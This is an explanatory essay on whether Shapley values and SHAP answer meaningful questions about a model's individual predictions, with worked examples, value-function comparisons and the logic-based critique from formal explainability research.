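# Do Shapley values answer the right question about a model's prediction?

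## What do Shapley values compute, and what might an explanation be asked?

Shapley values are a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who produced it together. Since around 2010, machine learning researchers have used the rule to explain individual outputs of predictive models. They treat the model's inputs as the players and its output as the payoff, and give each input a number as its share of the credit. The best-known software for this is SHAP. The paper that introduced it had more than 34,000 citations as of May 2025, according to Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, who want to replace SHAP (*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, 2026).

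### Models, features and scores

A model here is a function that takes the values of a list of variables, called features, and returns an output, called a prediction. The prediction may be a number, such as a house price, or a category. A bank might use a model that takes an applicant's income, age and outstanding debt and returns the probability that the applicant will repay a loan. A learning algorithm fits the function to past cases, and the result may combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights. A loan officer could inspect every tree or weight and still not know why the model gave one applicant a probability of 0.3 and another 0.8.

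Feature attribution is a common response to this difficulty. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes it as assigning each feature a score for its influence, either on a single prediction (a local explanation) or on the model's behaviour across a whole dataset (a global one). The argument over Shapley values is mostly about local scores.

For some models, each feature's contribution to a prediction is easy to find. Suppose a credit score is a weighted sum in which every thousand dollars of income adds 2 points, and an applicant earns ten thousand dollars more than the average applicant. Income then accounts for 20 points of the gap between this applicant's score and the average score, whatever the values of the other features. But when features interact, so that the effect of income depends on debt, for example, income no longer has a single effect.

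The Shapley value is one way to summarise, in one number per feature, how a prediction changes when every possible combination of features is hidden. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, use a small example to show why hiding features one at a time is not enough. The result of "1 OR 1" is 1, and someone who knows Boolean logic can still give that answer when either value alone is hidden, because the other suffices. By this test neither value contributed anything, although together they determined the result. Covert and colleagues count 26 explanation methods that work by simulating the removal of features.

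### The Shapley value of a game

A cooperative game has n players and a function v that gives, for every group S of players, the payoff v(S) that the group can secure on its own. The empty group earns nothing. Game theorists call v the characteristic function, while researchers who study explanation often call it the value function. The problem is how the players should divide the payoff if they all work together.

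Lloyd Shapley published his answer in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*. His main aim, rather than fairness, was to say what having to play a given game is worth to a player, so that the theory could handle situations in which one game depends on another. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) later described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random.

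The definition has two steps. The marginal contribution of player i to a group S is the amount by which the payoff rises when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). It can be negative. Now let the players arrive one by one in a random order, and credit each with the marginal contribution made on arrival. The Shapley value of player i is the average of these credits over all possible orders:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

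The sum runs over the n! orders in which n players can arrive, and P stands for the players who arrive before i in a given order.

Shapley's example in the 1967 paper is a landlord who owns a cornfield and some peasants who own no land. Suppose there are two peasants, and the field yields 6 units of corn with one labourer and 9 with two. The landlord does not work, and the peasants can grow nothing without land. A landlord who arrives first adds 0, one who arrives second adds 6, and one who arrives last adds 9. All three positions are equally likely, so the landlord's value is the average of these amounts, 5. The peasants are interchangeable and split the remaining 4, so each gets 2.

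The 9 units of corn could be divided in many other ways, and the usual argument for this one is a uniqueness theorem, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko state with four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies. Under efficiency, the players' shares add up to the payoff of the whole group. Under symmetry, two players get equal shares if they would add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them. Under the null player axiom (also called "dummy"), a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. Under additivity, if a game's payoffs are the sums of the payoffs of two other games, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in those two.

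Shapley needed only three axioms because his original version of efficiency also covers null players. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* sets out, this version applies to any group T whose members alone determine every payoff, and it requires their shares to add up to v(T). Adding a null player to T leaves the total unchanged, so the null player's share must be zero. Symmetry and the treatment of null players are easy to accept as fair. Additivity is harder to justify as fair, but the theorem depends on it. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that if any one of symmetry, null player and additivity is dropped, a rule other than the Shapley value also satisfies the remaining axioms.

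The formula is slow to compute because twenty players can form more than a million groups, and each additional player doubles that number. Software therefore often estimates the average from a random sample of orders.

### From games to SHAP

To turn a model into a game, we treat its features as players and define the payoff v of a group of features as the output we assign to the model when only those features are known. This is the actual prediction when all the features are known, and some kind of average output when none are. For the groups in between, we have to choose what to fill in for the unknown features, because most models cannot run with income or age left blank. Game theory doesn't specify what to fill in, and Shapley's theorem takes v as given.

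Štrumbelj and Kononenko filled the gaps by averaging the model's output over every possible combination of values for the unknown features, weighting each combination equally. They then subtracted the average output with nothing known, so that the empty group would have a payoff of zero, as game theory requires. This doesn't change the scores, because the subtracted amount cancels out of every marginal contribution. In the "1 OR 1" example, the average output over the four possible inputs is 3/4, and knowing either value raises it to 1. Whichever value comes first in the order gets 1/4 and the other gets 0, so each scores 1/8, rather than the 0 it would get if values were hidden one at a time.

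They had in mind an explanation that briefly describes how a prediction differs from what one would expect without knowing anything about the case. In their example, a simple model estimates a Titanic passenger's chance of survival at 32% without any details about the passenger and 67% with them. Being female accounts for the rise, while travelling third class lowers the estimate and being an adult lowers it slightly.

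Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach its present name, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), and much of its standing. They observed that six existing explanation methods all express a prediction as a base value plus one number for each feature. They then set three requirements. The base value and the numbers must add up to the prediction. A feature absent from the input must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of which other features are present, that feature's number must not fall. Only Shapley values meet all three, so methods built on other principles must violate at least one. Lundberg and Lee also released software for SHAP and showed how to estimate all the scores at once by fitting a weighted linear regression. This technique, which they named Kernel SHAP,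 needs fewer runs of the model than estimating each feature's score separately.

### Filling in the unknown features

Two ways of filling in the unknown features now dominate. Both draw values from a reference distribution, also called background data, which is the set of inputs that the explained input is compared with. This is often the model's training data. Below, x_S denotes the known values and X_rest denotes the unknown features, drawn at random.

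The conditional value function draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

The interventional value function draws them from their distribution regardless of the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

If an applicant is 22 and their years of employment are among the unknown features, the conditional method fills in employment histories typical of 22-year-olds. The interventional method draws employment histories from the whole pool, so some of the model's inputs describe a 22-year-old who has worked for thirty years. The term "interventional" comes from causal analysis, because the calculation imitates an experimenter who sets some features by hand and so breaks their usual connection with the others.

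The conditional and interventional value functions are equal when features are statistically independent, but they can differ a great deal otherwise. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example of a model that has two features, x and y, but ignores x and computes y squared. In nearly all of the data, x is 1 and y is equally likely to be 1 or 2; very rarely, both are 5. For the input (5, 5), the prediction is 25, about 22.5 above the average. Under the conditional value function, x and y each get half of that difference, because learning that either one is 5 reveals that the other is too. Under the interventional value function, y gets all of it and x gets none.

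Which result is right depends on what one wants to know. An auditor who suspects that a harmless-looking feature stands in for a forbidden one may want the conditional score, because it reflects the statistical link between them. Someone who wants to know which inputs the function uses will find the same score wrong. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because the conditional function requires a second model, of how all the features are statistically related, while the interventional function requires running the original model on combinations of feature values that never occur. For example, if one feature is defined as the product of two others, the interventional calculation will routinely use inputs for which that equality fails. The scores will then depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data.

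SHAP itself uses both. Lundberg and Lee define the scores with the conditional expectation, but suggest approximating it as if the features were independent to make the computation manageable. As Kumar and colleagues point out, Kernel SHAP therefore estimates the interventional quantity in practice, while a method for decision trees that Lundberg and others published in 2018 estimates the conditional one. Sundararajan and Najmi favour another option, which replaces the unknown features with the values of one chosen reference input, a "baseline". They argue more broadly that the uniqueness theorem gives one set of scores for each v but does not determine which v to use, so a feature has no single Shapley value until someone chooses v.

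### The two-feature model

A small model from *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) illustrates the calculation. It has two features, each either 0 or 1, and all four possible inputs are equally likely.

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), whose output is 1. The features are independent, so the conditional and interventional value functions agree. With nothing known, the expected output is the average of all four rows, so v(none) = 3/4. Knowing only that x1 = 1 leaves the last two rows, so v(1) = 1. Knowing only that x2 = 1 leaves the rows with outputs 3/2 and 1, so v(2) = 5/4. Knowing both leaves only the last row, so v(both) = 1.

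Two features can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x2, then x1 | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 1/4 |

So x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1/4. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average output, 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, as efficiency requires.

The score of 0 for x1 comes from cancellation. Learning that x1 = 1 raises the expected output when x2 is unknown, and lowers it by the same amount when x2 = 1 is already known, because the expected output given x2 = 1 alone is above 1. The null player axiom doesn't apply, since x1 changes the expected output in both orders. Létoffé and colleagues designed the model to produce this cancellation. In their general version, the first two outputs are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, where α can be chosen freely (the table uses α = 1/4). The score is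 then 0 for x1 and α for x2, however large α is.

The scores also depend on the reference distribution, even when the model and the input stay fixed. Suppose that the two features always have the same value in the data, half the time 0 and half the time 1. The average output is now 1/4, leaving a difference of 3/4 to divide. Under the conditional value function, either feature determines the other, so each scores 3/8. Under the interventional value function, x1 scores 1/4 and x2 scores 1/2, partly because the calculation uses the output 3/2 for the input (0, 1), which never occurs. The same function now has three different pairs of scores at the same input, and all three are correct Shapley values.

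### Explanations as answers to questions

Even if the scores are computed correctly, they may not explain anything. Philosophers of science have described an explanation as an answer to a question, so we can't judge one without knowing the question. Bas van Fraassen developed this idea in *The Scientific Image* (1980), where he argued that the same why-question can mean different things in different contexts. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean why Adam, rather than someone else, ate it, why he ate an apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than leaving it alone. The context has to supply both the alternatives and the kind of fact that would count as a relevant answer. About ten years later, Peter Lipton worked out the case in which the questioner names the alternative by asking "why P rather than Q?", where Q is called the foil.

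People who want an explanation of a model's output are in the same position. If the bank refuses an applicant a loan because of the model's prediction, the applicant might be asking any of at least six questions.

- What guarantees this output? An auditor may want to know which of the applicant's details were enough to settle the refusal, whatever the rest had been.
- Why this output rather than that one? The applicant may have expected a smaller loan, and want to know why the answer was a flat refusal.
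- What happens if a feature moves? An analyst at the bank may want to know how far the predicted probability would shift if the applicant's income rose by a tenth.
- What should I change? The applicant may want to know what would get the loan approved next year, and at what cost.
- Which features can be dropped? The developers may want a cheaper model that needs less information about each customer.
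- What caused this? A court may want to know whether the applicant's age was a cause of the refusal.

These questions can have different answers. An applicant's age might guarantee a refusal but be useless as advice, since the applicant can't change it. The developers might be able to drop a feature that the current model relies on heavily, because another feature carries the same information. Some of the questions are only about the function, while others also concern the data, or the people and institutions around the model, and can't be answered by inspecting the function alone.

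Writers on feature attribution have often not stated the question they want it to answer. Lundberg and Lee begin by asking why a model makes a certain prediction, then list several things a good interpretation would provide: an appropriate degree of trust, ideas for improving the model, and insight into the process it represents. Those are different purposes, and one set of attributions might serve one of them well and another badly. Létoffé and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, distinguish explanations that select a set of features from attributions, which give each feature's relative importance. They say the first kind answers a "Why?" question, because the values of the selected features are enough to yield the prediction. But "importance" doesn't specify a question until one says what the feature is important for, and much of the disagreement is about what that should be.

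Critics say that scores such as 0 for x1 and 1/4 for x2 mislead people about which features matter to a prediction. Some critics, including Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the choice of value function rather than Shapley's formula. Defenders reply that the scores correctly answer a precise question about averages, and that readers are mistaken when they treat them as the answer to a different question.

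## Which question does a Shapley value answer?

A feature's SHAP score tells us how far revealing that feature's value moves the model's expected output, on average over all orders in which the features could be revealed. Someone who knows the model and its reference distribution but can't see the input would start with the average output as their estimate. They would then learn the feature values one at a time, in random order, and update the estimate after each one until it reached the actual prediction.

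In the two-feature model, x1 raises the estimate by 1/4 in one order and lowers it by 1/4 in the other, so its average effect is 0. The 0 correctly describes the average, but it doesn't mean that x1 never changes the estimate.

The case for Shapley values is strongest when they are used to answer only this question. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output, and averaging over feature orders avoids an arbitrary choice about which feature goes first. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that asking why one output is far from the average is especially useful for understanding outliers. A defender can also accept that other questions have other correct answers. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares Shapley values with minimal sets of features that suffice for a prediction,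 and treats the two as equally valid accounts of the same model.

Because the question concerns a gap from the average, a feature's score depends on how unusual its value is. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2. x1 is 2 in 90% of cases, and x2 is 2 in 10%. For the input (2, 2), x1 scores 0.1 and x2 scores 0.9, although the model treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues disagree, because the value further from its mean contributes more to the output's distance from its mean. They are right if the question is about deviation from the average, because x1 is usually 2 and so does little to distinguish this case.

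### One question for each value function

The guessing game matches the conditional value function, since a guesser who learns one value can use it to infer others. The interventional value function matches a procedure that draws an input at random from the reference distribution, replaces its values with those of the explained input one at a time, in random order, and runs the model after each replacement. A feature's score is the average change in the output when its value is replaced. A feature that the model ignores can get a nonzero score in the guessing game, because its value is informative about other features, but not in the replacement procedure.

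Janzing and colleagues argue that the replacement procedure is the right one. Their simplest example is a model that returns x1 and does not use x2, in a population where the two features are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), both features have a conditional score of 1/4, because knowing x2 is enough to determine x1. Under the interventional value function, x1 scores 1/2 and x2 scores 0.

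They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into a program. Real characteristics may cause one another or have common causes. Inside the program, however, the numbers cause the output, and anyone can change one of them without changing the rest. In Judea Pearl's theory of causality, one finds the average effect of such a change by drawing the remaining features from their joint distribution regardless of the known values, as the interventional value function does. This requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the program.

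Janzing and colleagues concluded that Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the wrong quantity, the conditional expectation, and then approximated it with the right one. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve the software by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately. They also explained how x2, which the model ignores, can get a nonzero score without violating the null player axiom. The axiom requires a zero score only for a feature that never changes the game's payoff, and x2 does change the payoff when the game is built from conditional expectations.

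They supported the argument with experiments on linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphone sensors. They compared each feature's score with the feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean, and the interventional scores were closer to this product. But the product is the interventional score of a linear model, so the comparison was circular. The causal argument is better evidence. It shows which value function to use for questions about how the program responds to its inputs, but it gives no reason not to ask what a feature's value reveals.

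Sundararajan and Najmi drew a more sceptical conclusion from the variety of possible games. They listed seven approaches to explaining single predictions that drew on Shapley's idea but could give very different results, and they argued that this variety made it meaningless to appeal to the Shapley value's uniqueness. In one test, they fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients that used only three of the ten available features, yet the conditional scores of the other seven were not zero.

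They also found a problem with taking the conditional distribution directly from the training data. For example, if no other patient in the data has the same blood pressure, revealing it identifies the patient, and the estimate then equals the model's prediction for that patient. When every feature has a unique value like this, whichever is revealed first gets all the credit. Averaged over all orders, the features receive equal scores whatever the model computes. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close values must be to count as equal.

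The option they favour fills in unknown features from one baseline input. Its uniqueness theorem is about the model itself rather than a game built from the model, and it needs extra requirements. For example, converting a feature's values from Celsius to Fahrenheit must not change its score. The user still has to choose the baseline, which is the case to compare the input with. Interventional scores average over many such comparisons.

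Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, replied to the "catch-22" objection in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They argued that both value functions are sound and that the choice depends on the application. Someone who wants to understand a particular model should use interventional scores, which are "true to the model". Someone who wants to learn about the world the data came from may prefer conditional scores, which are "true to the data".

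Chen and colleagues illustrated the difference between interventional and conditional scores with a feature that the model never uses. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then calculated scores for these four features and for body mass index (BMI), which they had left out. The interventional score of BMI was zero. Its conditional score was not, because BMI is correlated with features that the model does use, and including it lowered the conditional scores of those features. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help auditors find stand-ins for a sensitive feature, but acknowledge that a simple analysis of correlations could too.

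The researchers designed two further experiments to show each value function at its best. The first used a model of loan default. For each applicant, they replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting with the highest-scoring features. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they ranked features by interventional scores. This was to be expected, because on the scale where such a model is a weighted sum, a feature's interventional score is exactly the change from setting it to its average.

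The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, and fitted a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores, because the model could pick the wrong gene from a group, while conditional scores spread credit across the group. However, interventional scores did about as well when the researchers fitted a different linear model that spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. So even when the question is about the world, changing the model may work as well as changing the value function.

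The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) extends the point to other ways of scoring features. It concludes that none is free of assumptions and that researchers should report the ones they make. For Shapley values, the user's choice of value function and reference distribution determines the exact question they answer.

### Main effects and shared interactions

A second, equally exact interpretation of the scores does not use random orders. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) shows that every value function splits a prediction into an average, a main effect for each feature, and an interaction for each group of two or more features. A feature's main effect is the change in the expected output when only that feature is known. The interaction of two features is the expected output when both are known,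 minus the average and their two main effects. The interaction of a larger group is calculated the same way, by subtracting the average and all the main effects and interactions of the smaller groups within it.

For the two-feature model at (1, 1), the parts are:

| Part | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | v(none) | 3/4 |
| Main effect of x1 | 1 − 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Main effect of x2 | 5/4 − 3/4 | 1/2 |
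| Interaction of x1 and x2 | 1 − 3/4 − 1/4 − 1/2 | −1/2 |

The Shapley value gives each feature its own main effect and an equal share of every interaction in which it takes part. Here each feature takes half of −1/2, so x1 gets 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 and x2 gets 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. In general:

φ(i) = main effect of i + 1/2 × (sum of its two-way interactions) + 1/3 × (sum of its three-way interactions) + …

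The two readings agree because an interaction affects the expected output only once the last of its features is added. In a random order, each feature in a group of three is last a third of the time, so on average each is credited with a third of the group's interaction.

Bordt and von Luxburg also prove the converse, that every way of splitting the model into such parts corresponds to one value function. Choosing between the conditional and interventional functions therefore means choosing what counts as a main effect and what as an interaction. In the model that returns x1 and ignores its copy x2, the conditional function gives each feature a main effect of 1/2 and the pair an interaction of −1/2, because the second value adds nothing once the first is known. The interventional function gives x1 a main effect of 1/2 and sets everything else to zero.

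A generalised additive model is a sum of separate curves of any shape, one for each feature, with no interactions. For such a model, interventional scores recover every curve exactly, apart from a constant, even if the features are strongly correlated. Conditional scores are guaranteed to do this only if the features are independent. The usual intuition that a SHAP score is "what this feature contributed" is therefore correct for a much wider class than linear models, at least with the interventional value function.

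When features interact, very different functions can produce the same scores, so the scores don't show whether a feature acted by itself or through others. A feature can even score zero because its interactions have opposite signs and cancel out. Reporting the interactions separately can help, and Bordt and von Luxburg define a family of scores that does this for groups of up to n features. But a model with ten features has 1,023 main effects and interactions, and large interactions are hard to measure. In tests on an artificial checkerboard pattern, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but estimating it precisely would have taken impractically many samples. Using the same method, they found that a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained to predict income relied on interactions among many features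 at once.

### Does anyone want this average?

Critics can accept all of this and still object that users rarely want the average. Kumar and colleagues doubt that averaging a feature's contributions over every possible group makes sense, because people who ask for explanations usually care about some comparisons more than others. Their strongest example is a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and each has an average of zero. If even one feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so the whole prediction is credited to whichever feature is added last. Averaged over all orders, each of the d features scores f(x)/d, whatever its value.

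When a model multiplies three features with the values 10, 1 and 0.5, the output is 5 and every feature scores 5/3, although one value is twenty times another. Kumar and colleagues compare this with a rule that always divides the total equally among the features that make any difference. That rule satisfies the symmetry and null-player axioms but violates additivity. Applied to a weighted sum, it would hide the weights, so it would be useless to someone trying to find which change in the data would move the prediction most. They argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for that purpose when the model is a product.

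The reply is that equal shares are right when no factor can act alone. If Shapley's landlord had only one peasant, the field would yield 6 units of corn with both of them and nothing with either alone. Neither has a better claim to the corn, whatever their individual talents, so each gets 3. In the product model, the value 10 adds nothing to the expected output until the other two values are known, and neither does the 0.5. The prediction has no main effects, only a single three-way interaction, so the factors have no separate effects that an unequal division could reflect.

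The equal split also depends on the features' averages being zero. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that each average 1, and their values are 10 and 2. The average output is 1 and the prediction is 20. The first feature scores 13.5 and the second 5.5, because fixing either one alone changes the expected output. So Shapley values can distinguish the factors of a product when the averages are not zero. The reply defends the scores as a division of credit, but it does not help the person Kumar and colleagues have in mind, who wants to know which input to change.

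The same four researchers later proposed a warning sign for such cases in *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021). It measures how far a feature is from making the same contribution to every group. They picture the groups of features as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two groups that differ by one feature. For a given feature, they write its marginal contributions on the edges where it joins and zeros on all the others. If the feature always contributes the same amount, some game has exactly these differences between neighbouring corners. Otherwise, they find the closest game by least squares. In that game, the payoff of the full group is the feature's Shapley value, and the differences left over are its residual.

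Two models can have the same Shapley values but different residuals. Suppose one model computes x1 + x2 + x3 and the other computes x1 + 2·x2·x3. If the features are independent with mean zero, each feature has a Shapley value of 1 in both models for the input (1, 1, 1). But raising x2 by one unit adds 1 to the output of the first model and 2 to that of the second. Every residual is zero in the first model, while x2 and x3 have non-zero residuals in the second, so the user can see that these features interact.

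Kumar and colleagues also describe an admissions model in which both features' Shapley values can be zero for an applicant even though gender matters. The model computes g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 for department 1 and −1 otherwise. It admits applicants whose result is above zero. A woman who applies to department 1 gets 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there gets 2 and is admitted. If both features average zero and are independent, the average output is also 0. The woman's prediction equals that average, so her Shapley values must sum to zero. The value for her gender is itself zero because half of the −2 interaction cancels gender's main effect of 1. That zero would badly mislead someone checking for discrimination, but the non-zero residual is a reason to look further.

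In the two-feature model, the size of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squares) is 1/4 for both features. A feature that never changed the expected output would have a residual of zero as well as a score of zero, so the residual distinguishes x1 from a true null player. The size alone does not show which features interact or in what direction.

Another proposal still averages a feature's contributions but changes the weights. With d features, a feature can join a group of any size from 0 to d − 1, and the Shapley value gives each size a weight of 1/d. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, object that contributions to groups of some sizes may be much more informative than others. They trace the equal weights to the efficiency axiom, which requires the scores to add up to the total. A user who only wants to rank features doesn't need the scores to add up this way, because multiplying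 every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged.

To compare rankings, Kwon and Zou reveal the features from the largest absolute score to the smallest and add up the distances between the expected output and the prediction that remain after each one. In a simulation with 100 correlated features, the total averaged 1.65 for Shapley values and 1.49 for a score based only on what each feature adds when it comes last, but that second score is harder to estimate. Their method, WeightedSHAP, tries several sets of weights and keeps the one that does best on the chosen measure. This reduced the total to 0.77. Since equal weights are among the options, WeightedSHAP can't do worse than the Shapley value on that measure. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a measure and that different users may need different ones.

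Their measure corresponds to a different question: which features, revealed first, bring the estimate closest to the prediction soonest? In the two-feature model, revealing x1 alone takes the expected output to 1, which is the prediction, while revealing x2 alone overshoots to 5/4. So x1 should rank first, but its Shapley value is 0 and x2's is 1/4. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking, but only if a feature's contribution on its own gets less than a quarter of the weight. The score of x1 is then negative, even though revealing x1 first raises the estimate to the prediction.

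## Can irrelevant features get credit and decisive ones none?

In the two-feature model, the output is 1 whenever x1 = 1, whatever the value of x2. Yet x1 has a Shapley value of 0, while x2 has one of 1/4. Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and, later, Olivier Létoffé have used examples like this one to argue against SHAP. They use formal logic to find which features are enough to determine an output, and show that Shapley values often rank the features differently.

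### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Let a be the input to explain, and let z be any input the model accepts. A set S of features guarantees the output if:

for every z: if z agrees with a on all features in S, then f(z) = f(a)

A set of features S is an abductive explanation (AXp) if the values of those features guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take, and no smaller set within S also guarantees it. For example, if an applicant's income and debt form an AXp for a refusal, the model refuses everyone with that income and that debt, but neither value alone guarantees a refusal.

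A contrastive explanation (CXp) is about changing the output. A set S can change the output if:

for some z: z agrees with a on all features outside S, and f(z) ≠ f(a)

A set of features S is a contrastive explanation (CXp) if changing only the features in S can change the output, and the same isn't true of any smaller set within S. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) treats an abductive explanation (AXp) as an answer to "why this prediction?" and a CXp as an answer to "why not some other prediction?"

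In the "1 OR 1" example, either value alone guarantees the result, so there are two AXps, {x1} and {x2}. The result becomes 0 only if both values change, so the only CXp is {x1, x2}.

Given all the explanations of one kind, one can compute all those of the other. An AXp must share at least one feature with every CXp, because otherwise one could change the output without changing any feature in the AXp. Conversely, if a set of features doesn't guarantee the output, changing some features outside it can change the output, and those features contain a CXp that the set misses. The AXps are therefore the minimal sets that overlap with every CXp, called minimal hitting sets. By the same argument, the CXps are the minimal hitting sets of the AXps. The idea goes back to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on finding the faulty parts of a system. For a decision tree, an algorithm can quickly list all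 the CXps, and one can then compute the AXps from them.

Finding a single AXp takes only one check per feature. The procedure starts with all the features and tries dropping each in turn, putting it back if the rest no longer guarantee the output. But each check has to cover every input that agrees with the remaining values, which is quick for decision trees but can be very slow for more complex models.

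A feature is relevant if at least one AXp contains it, and irrelevant otherwise. Because of the link between the two kinds of explanation, the relevant features are also exactly the features that appear in at least one CXp. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, stress that irrelevance is a demanding condition. A set that guarantees the output still guarantees it after an irrelevant feature is removed. But irrelevance is defined for one input at a time. In the two-feature model, x2 is irrelevant at (1, 1) and relevant at (0, 1), where the output depends on both values.

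### Two counterexamples

At (1, 1) in the two-feature model, x1 = 1 guarantees the output of 1. The value x2 = 1 does not, because the output would be 3/2 if x1 were 0. So {x1} is the only AXp. It is also the only CXp, because changing x2 alone has no effect. Yet the Shapley value is 0 for x1, the relevant feature, and 1/4 for x2, which is irrelevant.

The 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues includes a decision tree with three features, where x1 and x2 are 0 or 1 and x3 is 0, 1 or 2. If x1 = 1, the output is 1. If x1 = 0, the output is 4 for one input with x2 = 0, 7 for one input with x2 = 1, and 0 for the other four. Neither of the inputs with outputs 4 and 7 has x3 = 2. The input to explain is (1, 1, 2), with output 1.

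Here too, {x1} is the only AXp and the only CXp, so x2 and x3 are irrelevant. If all twelve inputs are equally likely, the expected outputs are:

| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 17/12 |
| x2 only | 5/3 |
| x3 only | 1/2 |
| x2 and x3 | 1/2 |
| x1, with or without others | 1 |

The features can arrive in six orders, which give these credits:

| Order | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Credit to x3 |
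|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first (two orders) | −5/12 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | −2/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −7/6 |
| x3 first (two orders) | 1/2 | 0 | −11/12 |
| Average over all six | 0 | 1/12 | −1/2 |

The decisive feature, x1, scores 0, and the irrelevant features score about 0.083 and −0.5. The score of x3 is large because x3 = 2 rules out the outputs 4 and 7. That matters only to someone who doesn't yet know x1, since x1 = 1 also rules out those outputs.

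Such cases are easy to construct. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, give formulas for any model of two 0/1 features in which x1 = 1 settles the output. Suppose the output is p when x1 = 1, q for the input (0, 1) and r for the input (0, 0), where p differs from both q and r. At (1, 1), the scores are:

score of x1 = p/2 − 3q/8 − r/8

score of x2 = (q − r)/8

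The score of x2 depends only on q and r, two outputs that the model never gives when x1 = 1, and not on the prediction p. The score of x1 is zero when p = 3q/4 + r/4, which holds in the two-feature model, where p = 1, q = 3/2 and r = −1/2. The ranking can be wrong even when the score of x1 isn't exactly zero. With the same q and r, x2 gets a larger score than x1 for every p between 1/2 and 3/2.

A result in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), the first paper of the series, helps explain the mismatch. Once a group of features guarantees the output, adding another feature doesn't change the expected output. A feature's score therefore comes entirely from groups that don't guarantee the output, and adding an irrelevant feature to those groups can still change the expected output. Marques-Silva and Huang suggest that the calculation should ignore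 some of these groups. They argue that although any set of players can form a coalition in a game, not every set of features should count when assigning importance.

This shows that Shapley values and relevance are different things. To call the scores misleading, the critics also need to show that a score should track relevance. They cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko's promise that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. They argue that an irrelevant feature has no influence, since one can always keep or change the prediction without relying on it. The null player axiom is narrower, because it covers only features that never change the expected output. Defenders of SHAP also dispute the critics' reading of "influence".

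### How often the scores and relevance disagree

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions that take four 0/1 features and return 0 or 1. Each function has 16 possible inputs. They treated all inputs as equally likely and computed exact Shapley values, so neither sampling error nor the choice between conditional and interventional value functions affects the results. The table shows how many functions have each kind of failure for at least one input. "Larger" means larger in absolute value.

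| Failure | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| An irrelevant feature and a relevant one have nonzero scores with the same sign | 55.03% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, with the same sign | 11.65% |
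| A relevant feature has a score of zero while an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% |

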